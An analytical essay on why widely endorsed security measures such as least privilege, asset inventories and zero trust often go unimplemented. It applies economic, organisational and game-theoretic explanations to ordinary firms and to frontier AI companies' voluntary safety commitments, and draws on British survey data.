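# Why widely endorsed safety recommendations go unimplemented, in computer security and at AI companies

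## The measures, the AI promises, and what counts as carrying them out

An implementation gap is the difference between how widely people endorse a safety measure and how far organisations carry it out. Computer security has well-known examples. Specialists, standards bodies and governments have long told organisations to limit what each employee can access and to keep a complete list of their equipment. More recently, they have also told organisations not to trust a computer merely because it is on the office network. Hardly anyone disputes this advice, yet many organisations have not followed it. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public safety promises, and some of these promises apply the same security advice to AI models.

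Explanations of the gap between endorsement and implementation range from bad incentives to bad advice, and choosing among them requires evidence of the gap's size. That size depends on what each measure requires and on when an organisation can fairly say it has carried the measure out.

### Three measures and their ages

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. In an office, the temp who books meeting rooms can open everybody's calendar but not the salary files. The technician who can reinstall any computer in the building reads her email from an ordinary account without that power. The classic statement is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles for computers that several people share. The sixth is that every program and every user should work with "the least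 set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They reasoned that an accident or error would then do less damage, and that there would be fewer programs to check after a suspected misuse. The idea is older than their paper, since they cite the military "need-to-know" rule as an example of it.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "do not represent absolute rules" and serve best as warnings. If a design breaks one, that is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should find out whether the trouble matters. On that reading, a firm that leaves a broad permission in place has followed the advice only if it first examined the permission carefully, and a network scan can't show whether it did.

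An asset inventory is a complete, current list of an organisation's devices, software and data. In an office, that includes the laptops and servers, but also the meeting-room printer, the old phone in a drawer that still receives company email, and the online spreadsheet service that the marketing team pays for with a company card. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes a widely used list of security controls, puts inventory first because "enterprises cannot defend what they do not know they have". Tripwire's *CIS Control 1*, a software vendor's guide, traces the list to 2008. Wesemann (2015), in *Critical Security Controls*, noted that that year's revision still put the inventory of devices first and the inventory of software second. He wrote that nobody can keep a network securely configured or up to date without them.

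The US government had met the problem earlier. Nextgov's *Calling for FISMA systems count* (May 2002) quoted a congressional subcommittee member on the year-2000 computer problem. She said most agencies had begun their preparations by listing all their computer systems, but "very few agencies have kept the inventory current". Congress made the inventory a legal duty that same year. The law, as published on the government's site govinfo, requires the head of each agency to "develop and maintain an inventory of major information systems". Amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints US law, show that two separate acts of 2002 inserted an inventory clause. The agencies had already shown that they could compile a list under a deadline, but few had maintained it.

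Zero trust means checking every request for access, and not trusting a request just because it comes from inside the network. Suppose an accountant at the office tries to open the customer database. In the older design, her computer can reach most systems once it is on the office network. Under zero trust, the system checks who she is, whether her laptop has its security updates and whether her job requires that database. It makes the same checks if she connects from a café.

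The name comes from John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, September 2010) compared the usual corporate network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle. Its main example was Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had access to the bureaus' passwords, and he set up a laptop that let accomplices download credit reports for two years after he left the job. They stole about 30,000 identities. Defences around the edge of a network do little to stop someone who already has the passwords. Instead of relying on those defences, Kindervag proposed securing access to every resource wherever the request comes from, strictly enforcing least privilege, and inspecting and logging all traffic.

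Ten years later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a fuller account. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area beyond it is trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. In the paper's model, a component called the policy engine grants or denies each request, using inputs such as the user's identity, the state of the device and any unusual behaviour. A second component, the policy administrator, then opens or refuses the connection through an enforcement point in front of the resource.

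The phrase "recommended for decades" is fair for least privilege, roughly fair for inventory and generous for zero trust. By late 2026 the 1975 statement of least privilege is fifty-one years old, the federal inventory duty is twenty-four and the CIS list is eighteen. The term "zero trust" is sixteen years old and its NIST definition is six, though Rose and colleagues trace the idea to the Jericho Forum, which was already arguing in 2004 against reliance on the network perimeter. They also say that federal agencies had been urged to adopt this kind of security for more than a decade, but that the technology of the time limited early programmes to enforcing mostly fixed rules at a few large choke points. Because of those limits, a firm in 2014 had a better excuse for lacking zero trust than for still giving every clerk administrator rights.

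The measures also overlap. *From Zero to 100*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, says that none of Kindervag's three concepts was particularly novel and that most IT professionals would recognise them as good hygiene. Least privilege, one of the three, also appears in the NIST definition. Inventory is a precondition, because nobody can judge a request for access to a database they don't know exists. According to *From Zero to 100*, an organisation that cannot see its own devices and data is likely to end up with an expensive, ineffective system. One missing inventory can therefore lead to poor figures on all three measures, which is a reason not to treat those figures as independent findings.

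### Five stages, and one firm's administrator accounts

People who say that a firm "does" least privilege may mean any of five things. The firm's leaders may have endorsed the measure by saying it is right. The firm may have promised it to an outsider, such as a customer or a regulator. It may have adopted the measure on paper, with a signed policy, a budget or a new product. The firm has implemented the measure only when it works in practice across the systems it ought to cover. The measure is effective if it then prevents or limits harm. A promise is also a form of endorsement, so the implementation gap is the gap between endorsing a measure in either way and having it work in practice. Whether a working measure prevents or limits harm is a separate question.

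Suppose a firm of 400 people has 60 administrator accounts, each able to install software, change settings and open anyone's files. In January the head of IT answers a survey and strongly agrees that staff should have only the access they need. In March the firm signs a contract with a hospital, promising to remove unnecessary administrator rights by the end of the year. In June the board approves a policy and buys software that grants administrator rights for only an hour at a time.

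By December the software manages 45 of the 60 accounts. The other 15 belong to a warehouse system whose supplier insists on permanent rights, and to two directors who complained. A later scan finds 30 unrecorded administrator accounts, including some that belong to people who left years ago and one that belongs to a backup program. In spring the firm hires a tester to break in. He tricks an employee into giving him her password, finds the backup program's account and can read every file in the company by the afternoon.

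A survey in January would count this firm as a supporter of least privilege, and an auditor who reads policies would pass it in June. In December, an auditor working from the firm's own list would find the work three-quarters done. The scan found 90 accounts, so the same 45 completed accounts make up only half. The tester would call the effort a failure. None of them would be wrong. The figure falls from three-quarters to half only because the firm's list was incomplete. A firm can only report coverage of the accounts it knows about, and the forgotten ones are the least likely to have had any attention.

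The vocabulary of zero trust makes this kind of confusion easy. Rose and colleagues define a zero trust architecture as "an enterprise's cybersecurity plan", which the organisation then deploys to produce a zero trust environment. A firm that has written the plan but not deployed it can therefore truthfully say that it has a zero trust architecture.

Sources disagree about how much credit partial work deserves. SecurityWeek's *Zero Trust Is 15 Years Old* argues that a network with 95% of its doors closed does not have zero trust, because an attacker will eventually find the open one. It also concedes that no single list of requirements suits all organisations, and that no product provides zero trust simply by being installed. Rose and colleagues are more lenient: they call their principles an ideal, accept that an organisation may not carry out every one in its purest form, and expect most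 organisations to run a mixture of old and new designs.

The hard line is right about some attacks, as the tester's afternoon illustrates, but it is a poor measure of progress. Nearly every organisation would fail it, so it would not distinguish a firm that has done most of the work from one that has done none. Least privilege also helps when it is only partly in place, because each account that loses unneeded rights is one fewer that a thief or a clumsy employee can do great damage with. Reporting the share of systems covered, and how the firm counted the total, is more informative than a yes or a no.

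### What the AI companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They said that they would:

1. test their models for severe dangers by having people inside and outside the company attack them, a practice called red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks;
3. invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights;
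4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether audio or images came from AI;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
7. give priority to research on the risks to society;
8. build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

Some of these are specific enough to check. Others, the last above all, would be hard to break.

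The second set came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates the eight earlier practices in its preamble, then goes much further. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework would set out the thresholds at which a model's risk, without adequate safeguards, becomes intolerable, how the company means to keep risk below them, and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep risk below the thresholds, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

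That is a strong promise, but the rest of the text gives the companies a fair amount of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate". Companies may change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. They promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the public benefit, and to share with governments what they cannot publish. A company that loosens its framework and publicly explains why may therefore still comply with the text, even if critics reject its reasons.

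Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a document that METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts as a framework for severe risks. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) compares the twelve documents and finds nine parts that they usually contain.

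| Part of the framework | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon | 9 |
| Model weight security | How it will keep thieves and unauthorised staff away from the weights | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | How it will stop users from drawing on dangerous abilities | 12 |
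| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a model from release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When it will test, for example before release and during training | 9 |
| Accountability | Who inside or outside the company checks that it follows the framework | 12 |
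| Updates | How and when it will revise the framework | 12 |

A tick in this table means that the document contains the measure, not that the company has carried it out. Even on paper, some of the Seoul promises have become weaker. All twelve companies agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain. METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although all four remain signatories. California and the European Union have since put parts of such frameworks into law.

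### Old measures inside the new promises

The promise to protect model weights most clearly repeats old security advice. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They encode its core capabilities, according to the American research institute RAND, and whoever copies them has the model. Protecting them mostly means limiting who has access. Microsoft's framework, in the extracts that METR collected, restricts the weights of its most capable models to core research staff and to safety and security teams. Meta's limits access to a core research team at its "high" risk level and to a small number of experts at "critical". Both apply the principle of least privilege. Microsoft also promises "access control list hygiene", which means keeping the lists of authorised people tidy. Saltzer and Schroeder included "access control list" in their glossary in 1975. Cohere lists multi-factor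 authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password) and just-in-time access, which grants rights only when someone needs them, much like the hourly administrator rights in the office example.

Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary of the British government's code of practice, lists keeping a comprehensive inventory of assets as a measure for both developers and operators of AI systems. For developers, it also lists proportionate protection of confidential training data or model weights.

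The record of ordinary firms applies directly to these promises because AI companies have to do the same work of finding accounts, trimming their rights and repeating this every month. The five stages also apply. Anthropic's framework, in the version METR quotes, calls for an audit that samples the "operating effectiveness" of its security controls as well as their design, so Anthropic evidently knew that a control can exist and not work. The framework tells outsiders that Anthropic planned such an audit, but not how it came out.

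The promises about thresholds and halting have no such history, and they are harder to score because most of them apply only under certain conditions. A firm owes its customers least privilege every day. But Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised a set of security measures "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in the dangerous areas it tracks, and Amazon's extra measures start once the company determines that a model has crossed a critical threshold. Until then, a company can keep its promise by doing nothing, and it uses its own tests to decide when the condition has been met. Google DeepMind also made one measure depend on its rivals. It recommends a higher security level for models able to automate the work of its own AI researchers than for any other danger on its list, and adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

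## Theories of why accepted advice is not carried out

A company might not do what it recommends because it fears losing ground to rivals by acting alone. Google DeepMind's condition that its whole field must adopt a measure together points to this reason. Economists, security researchers and sociologists have offered four others. The people who would pay for a measure may not be the people it protects. The measure may not be worth what it takes to carry out. An organisation may want to carry it out but be unable to. Or the organisation may get the benefit it wants just by endorsing the measure, without having to carry it out.

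Most of these theories originally concerned cash machines, home computer users, schools and hospitals, or a hypothetical race to build the first AI, rather than corporate networks. Each needs some adapting before it applies to a firm with too many administrator accounts.

### Harm that falls on somebody else

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that we should expect security problems wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. He drew this rule from the way different countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread.

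US banks spent less on security than European banks but had much less fraud. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) attributes this to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. British bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became lazy. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence that a firm is careful.

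Another of Anderson's examples comes from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian observed that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect herself, but would hardly pay $1 to stop her machine from attacking Amazon. Economists call such side effects on other people externalities, and Anderson and Moore compare this one to air pollution. Similarly, if thieves copy customers' data from a firm, the customers have to deal with the identity fraud, and the firm bears only the part of the harm that reaches it through fines, lawsuits or lost business.

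Incentives also explain some of the trouble with least privilege. Windows NT, Microsoft's business operating system of the 1990s, could limit what each program was allowed to do. Anderson noted that these controls were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator rights. Microsoft needed outside developers to write for its system, and strict limits would have made their work harder. The developers saved effort, but their customers got programs that needed far more access than the task did. The office firm's warehouse supplier likewise saves effort by keeping permanent rights.

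Customers can't avoid insecure software if they can't recognise it, so a company that pays for better security can't charge for it. Anderson and Moore compare this to the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Fifty good cars worth $2,000 each and fifty bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000.

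Even a firm that bears its own losses depends on other firms for its security. Anderson and Moore imagine a medieval city where each family guards one stretch of the wall. In a siege, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it, and adding families makes a weak stretch more likely. Similarly, a firm whose network connects to fifty suppliers benefits less from its own precautions if one supplier is careless, so it has less reason to take them.

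During the 1990s, many companies gave stock options to more and more employees so that staff would gain or lose with the firm. Anderson noted that this did not seem to make security managers prudent, which fits the theory badly. He left the reason open, but suggested that such managers might know too little about the threats to choose sensibly.

### How much a firm would choose to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned the choice into a calculation. In a simple version of their model, a firm picks the spending z that makes this total as small as possible:

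vL/(αz + 1) + z

Here v is the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing, L is the firm's loss from a breach, and α measures how effective the spending is. The fraction is the firm's expected loss after it spends z, and the second term is the spending itself.

With v = 0.6, L = £1,000,000 and α = 0.00001, the first £100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach, from 60% to 30%. The next halving, to 15%, costs another £200,000. The firm should stop when one more pound of spending reduces the expected loss by only one pound, which happens at z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α. Here αvL is 6 and its square root is about 2.45, so the firm should spend about £145,000.

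The result changes sharply when others bear part of the harm. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes L as the loss to the firm. Suppose a breach still does £1,000,000 of harm in total, but the firm bears only a share of it.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Spending that is best for the firm | Chance of a breach afterwards | Expected harm to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
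| All | £145,000 | 24% | £245,000 |
| One fifth | £9,500 | 55% | £548,000 |
| One sixth | £0 | 60% | £600,000 |

A firm that bears one fifth of the loss cuts its spending by more than nine-tenths. At one sixth, αvL is exactly 1, so the first pound spent saves only a pound and every later pound saves less. The firm can therefore calculate correctly and still spend nothing. A fine or a change in liability that raised its share from a tenth to a seventh would not change its spending, because both shares are below one sixth.

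A small α has the same effect as bearing a small share of the loss. If the measure worked only a sixth as well, the best spending would again be zero, even for a firm that bore all the harm. α may be small because the advice is poor or because the firm is bad at turning money into protection. A firm that spends nothing may therefore have bad incentives, bad advice or too little skill, and its accounts won't show which.

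The model depends on v and L, which firms rarely know accurately, and the α above is invented. The formula treats protection as a single purchase with smoothly diminishing returns, whereas an asset inventory needs work every month and does little until other measures use it. The model also ignores careless suppliers. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), which is part of the authors' own university, says that tests in several settings have at least partially confirmed the model.

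Leaving a system unprotected can be a sound economic decision rather than neglect. Gordon and Loeb concluded that a firm should spend only a small fraction of its expected loss on security, and in the version above the best amount is never more than a quarter of that loss. They added that a firm may do better to protect moderately vulnerable data than the most vulnerable, which can be extremely expensive to secure. The simple formula above doesn't reproduce this second result, since its best spending always rises with v.

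### Advice that costs more than it saves

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that ordinary users, whom security specialists often describe as lazy, are mostly making a sound decision when they ignore security advice, because following it takes more of their time than the attacks would.

Herley's main example is phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to collect passwords. The standard advice was to inspect web addresses for signs of a fake. Herley valued the time of the 180 million American adults who were online at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. If each of them spent one minute a day checking addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year. He had earlier estimated that phishing caused direct losses of about $60 million a year in the United States. Even if checking stopped every attack, the time spent would be worth about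 265 times the direct losses prevented.

He also made the comparison in time alone, which avoids assigning a monetary value to users' time. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent ten hours recovering, the average loss across all users would be about 2.2 minutes a year, while the precaution would take each user 365 minutes a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people would take a minute a day to check web addresses. Someone who checks only when logging in to her bank needs far less time. The $60 million leaves out indirect costs, which Herley thought could be larger. For example, if a tenth of Wells Fargo's customers needed a $10 password reset, that bank alone would pay $48 million. People were also already taking some care when these losses occurred. If everybody stopped, criminals would presumably try harder, and caution would turn out to save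 more than $60 million.

Part of Herley's case is the incentive explanation again. American banks generally refunded the victims, so a careful user was mostly saving the bank's money. But the comparison with total losses doesn't depend on who pays. If a precaution costs more than all the harm it could prevent, society is worse off too, and shifting the losses to users would only push them into wasting time.

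Herley argues that experts go on endorsing such advice because they don't bear the burden it creates. They lose nothing by adding a new tip, but anyone who withdraws an old one takes a risk for no personal benefit. He compares users' attention to a common pasture that villagers overgraze. This explains one of the stranger features of the implementation gap, which is that almost no one dissents openly.

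Herley was writing about individuals, and he thought much of the advice, perhaps most of it, did some good. Firms differ from home users in ways that weaken his argument. Suppose getting administrator rights an hour at a time takes each of the office firm's 60 administrators five minutes a working day, or about 1,100 hours a year in total. The firm pays for those hours, but it also suffers if a thief takes over one of the accounts, and a single account may be enough to expose all its files. Much of the work of least privilege also falls on a few technicians rather than the whole staff. Surveys have found that most breaches cost firms little, which supports the poor-advice explanation, but the explanation is weakest for measures that demonstrably prevent the rare expensive breaches.

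### Organisations that want to and cannot

A firm may accept the advice and have every reason to follow it, yet lack the capacity to do so. Herley cites Beautement, Sasse and Wonham's idea of a "compliance budget", which holds that people and organisations have a limited capacity to follow new instructions. Once they have used it up, they can take on one measure only by dropping another. Herley counted 51 tips in the US government's advice to home users, each leading to at least a full page of text. IT departments face a similar limit, since the few people who should be trimming access rights also have to fix the printers and install the new payroll system.

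Old systems make accepted advice harder to carry out. The office firm can't simply remove the warehouse supplier's permanent rights, because the warehouse might stop. It would have to replace the system, retrain the staff and move the data to fix about 13 of 90 accounts. Anyone who still depends on programs written when everything ran with administrator rights has the same problem.

Another theory is that organizations carry out the advice once but don't maintain the result. If an asset inventory is perfect on 1 January, and 3% of the correct entries go out of date each month with nobody fixing them, only 69% are still right a year later. Most federal agencies' year-2000 lists lapsed in this way. A project with a deadline gets a budget and a manager, but keeping a list current has no end date and brings little credit.

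Research outside security offers some evidence that gaps between policy and practice can arise without any plan. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews, as part of a European research project on corporate responsibility. Companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned, and an outsider who saw only the gap could not have told which.

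Organisations that say they cannot follow advice are often unwilling to pay for it, which weakens the capability explanation. The office firm could replace its warehouse system if it cared enough. Anderson and Moore note that about the same proportion of large IT projects seemed to fail in 2006 as thirty years earlier, despite much better tools. They infer that incentives and organisational behaviour matter as much as complexity. The clearest support for the capability explanation would be firms that bear nearly all of their own losses, spend accordingly on security, and still have forgotten accounts.

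### Rewards for the policy alone

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) used a No Smoking sign to illustrate a theory of why organisations adopt rules they do not follow. The sign helps protect a building's owner against a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone obeys it.

Meyer and Rowan start from the shared belief that a properly run organisation has certain departments, procedures and experts. They call such beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking the results. An organisation that displays the expected features gains legitimacy, meaning that others accept it as sound, and legitimacy brings money, support and protection from blame. But the expected procedures are too general to fit the details of daily work, so following them exactly would often get in the way. The organisation therefore keeps the formal policy for show and carries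 on working as before. Sociologists call this separation of policy from practice decoupling.

When an organisation's practice differs from its policy, an inspection is dangerous because it could reveal the difference. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect such organisations to keep inspection to a minimum, and they expect outsiders to cooperate. For example, the hospital that signed a contract with the office firm can show its own auditors the firm's promise. If the hospital paid for a scan that found 30 forgotten administrator accounts, it would have to deal with the problem and perhaps replace the supplier.

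Meyer and Rowan thought that the people involved mostly act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. They limited their theory to cases where outsiders have trouble judging the product. Buyers can inspect a car, so car makers have less room for ceremony than schools do. Security is hard to judge, as schooling is, because a firm that had no breach last year may have been careful or lucky.

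The theory is easiest to test when financial records show whether a promise was kept. Few security promises can be checked so simply. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied large American companies that adopted plans to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted signs that companies were keeping their managers under control. Some companies bought the shares, but others did little or nothing to carry out their plans.

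If a symbol of trustworthiness is cheap, the firms that most need to look respectable have the most reason to buy it. Anderson and Moore report that the researcher Edelman found about 3% of websites to be malicious, compared with about 8% of sites with a trust certificate from one large vendor.

Bromley and Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that pressure for accountability has pushed organisations to do what their policies say. In their view, a gap between means and ends is now more common than one between policy and practice. The organisation carries out the practice faithfully, but the practice does not achieve its purpose. In a firm, every manager might review her team's access rights each quarter, as the policy requires, and approve all of them in two minutes. In the terms used for the office firm, the measure is in place but not effective. Bromley and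 Powell expect such organisations to grow more complicated, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main work. This version of the theory is close to Herley's, since in both people put real effort into something that does little good.

Both papers leave open what the people applying the pressure want. *Do policymakers mean what they say* (Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the usual assumption in theories of decoupling that policymakers are sincere. A government that mainly needs to be seen acting may be content with a signed document.

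The symbolic explanation can fit almost any gap between endorsement and practice after the fact. A half-finished project looks like a show to a suspicious observer. Supporting this explanation over the others therefore requires evidence that the firm was rewarded as soon as it endorsed the measure, and preferably that practice was worse where nobody could observe it.

### Races and promises to pause

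*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which every team cuts safety even though none wants an accident. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Taking precautions slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

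When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, one of the n teams can raise its chance of winning by ε/μ if it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the teams settle at that level of safety, or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

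When μ and enmity (e) both equal 1 and there are two teams, each chooses a safety level (s) of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose full safety, and five teams face a 60% chance of disaster.

Unlike Anderson's banks, the teams in this model do not pass the harm to somebody else. If there is a disaster, the winner loses everything it hoped to gain. It takes the risk because it would probably lose to a rival if it were more careful.

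Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capability makes disaster more likely. In their example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both know each team's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. It doesn't follow that openness about safety precautions would do harm, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race.

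The model is a thought experiment with one winner, one round and no customers or courts. It also applies poorly to ordinary security, where a firm that cuts its number of administrator accounts doesn't lose the market to a competitor, and benefits even if no other firm does the same. Anderson and Moore make the related point that some new security technologies benefit their users only after enough others have adopted them, so adoption never starts if everyone waits. SSH and IPsec, two standards for protecting network connections, spread because each firm could benefit from adopting them on its own.

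An AI company that pauses alone gets no such private benefit. Suppose companies A and B have both promised to stop developing any model that passes a danger level, and each now has one. In the invented payoffs below, A's are listed first and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the promise | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks the promise | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

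A does best by doing what it expects B to do. If B pauses, pausing gives A 4 rather than 3, and if B carries on, carrying on gives A 2 rather than 0. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, the companies may both pause or both carry on, depending on what each believes the other will do. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above two in three. A reliable outside check can help both companies pause by giving each one reason to believe the other will.

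Now suppose a company that carries on alone gains 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it would take most of the market. Breaking the promise is then better whatever the rival does. It brings 5 rather than 4 if the rival pauses, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival carries on. Both companies therefore break it and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and outside checks alone don't solve it, because if A has proof that B has paused, A can be sure of getting 5 by carrying on.

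A fine of more than 1 on any company that breaks the promise turns the game back into a stag hunt, in which pausing is best if the rival pauses. A fine of more than 2 makes pausing best whatever the rival does. Companies that face the same choice every year may also keep their promises without a fine, if each can respond to a broken promise by breaking its own next time.

All of this assumes both companies would rather pause together than race. A company that privately considers the danger exaggerated would give a joint pause, in the top left corner, a lower number, and its complaint about competitors would be an excuse. The reasons AI companies give when they revise real pause promises are evidence about which of these situations they are in.

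### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be true at once, even of the same firm, but they lead to different expectations. The table shows what to expect if each were the only explanation. Its entries are inferences from the arguments above, not quotations.

The capability and symbolic-adoption explanations are easy to confuse because both predict that firms will report carrying out more of the advice than measurements find. If the cause is capability, this overreporting is an honest error and should shrink when a firm gets better staff and tools, whereas overreporting due to symbolic adoption should shrink when outsiders start to check.

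| Explanation | Self-reports against measurements | Who adopts first | Effect of penalties | Promises that outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives | Roughly agree, unless buyers reward good answers | Firms that bear most of their own losses | Strong once the firm's share of the harm is large enough, and little before that | Firms keep them if customers or regulators act on the results |
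| Poor advice | Roughly agree; firms skip the measure where risk is low | Firms with the most to lose or the lowest costs | More compliance, but little less harm | Firms keep them to the letter, with little gain in safety |
| Capability | Reports are too high, because firms overlook systems they have forgotten | Large, well-staffed firms with newer systems | Weak; money, staff and simpler tools do more | Firms deliver late or in part, even when they are trying |
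| Symbolic adoption | Reports are much too high, most of all where nobody looks | Firms under the most public pressure, on paper | More policies, unless the penalty depends on measured practice | Firms keep them far better than vague ones, and avoid making them |
| Competition | Roughly agree; firms openly point to their rivals | Firms with a safe lead, or all firms together | Strong if every rival faces the same penalty | Firms keep them if they would pause whenever a rival does; checks alone fail if breaking always pays |

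## What organisations report and what measurements of their systems show

One way to tell the explanations apart is to compare what organisations report with what scans of their systems find. Governments, consultancies and security companies have published both kinds of figures. But the figures come from different organisations and often count different things, so a large difference between a survey and a scan doesn't by itself show that anyone exaggerated.

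### What British firms report

The broadest recent self-reports come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, 1,085 charities and 577 schools, colleges and universities, mostly by telephone, and it also held 44 longer interviews. Ipsos left out sole traders and businesses without computers or an online presence, and it weighted the answers to match the country's businesses by size, sector and region.

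The respondent was whoever the firm named as most responsible for cyber security. In firms with fewer than ten staff, that was often the chief executive or the owner, and only 3% of respondents in these firms had an IT job. Most British businesses are this small, so the figures for all businesses mostly reflect their answers.

Some of the questions follow Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that certifies firms with basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection against malicious software, and updates.

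| What the respondent reported | All businesses | Businesses with 250 or more staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security is a high priority for senior managers | 72% | 100% |
| Only specific users have administrator and access rights | 73% | 96% |
| Some use of two-factor authentication | 47% | 90% |
| A policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 73% |
| A list of critical assets | 29% | 70% |
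| Controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas | 24% | 70% |
| A Cyber Essentials certificate | 5% | 35% |

About 30% of businesses also monitor what their users do (33% in the survey's detailed results).

These answers show no implementation gap for least privilege, since as many firms say they restrict administrator rights as call security a priority. But the question is easy to answer with a yes, because even the office firm with 60 administrators among its 400 staff could truthfully say that it restricts those rights to specific users. The question about two-factor authentication has a similar problem, since a firm that requires it for one application counts the same as a firm that requires it everywhere.

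Large firms do far better on every measure. The capability explanation predicts this, because large firms have specialists, but the incentive explanation can also account for it, because they have more to lose. It is more informative that three in ten large firms have no list of their critical assets, even though all of them call security a high priority and presumably have the money and staff to make one. Only 155 large businesses took part, so a figure of 70% could easily be seven points out in either direction, even before allowing for weighting. The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026), judged the survey clear and insightful but told DSIT to state its margins of error more plainly.

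Nearly five times as many businesses report having the controls as hold the certificate. If firms mainly wanted the certificate, it should be more common than the controls. The gap is weak evidence against symbolic adoption, because only 17% of businesses had heard of the scheme, and some of the 24% that report the controls might fail an assessment.

The change over one year fits the theory better. The share of large businesses with a certificate rose from 21% to 35%, while their answers about most technical controls stayed about the same. Customers were also asking for certificates more often, as the share of large businesses that required suppliers to hold some security certificate rose from 21% to 41%. Many of the newly certified firms may already have had the controls, in which case the certificate was accurate but added little protection. One charity told interviewers that it was considering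 the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, as "a means to an end" because insurers were starting to ask for it.

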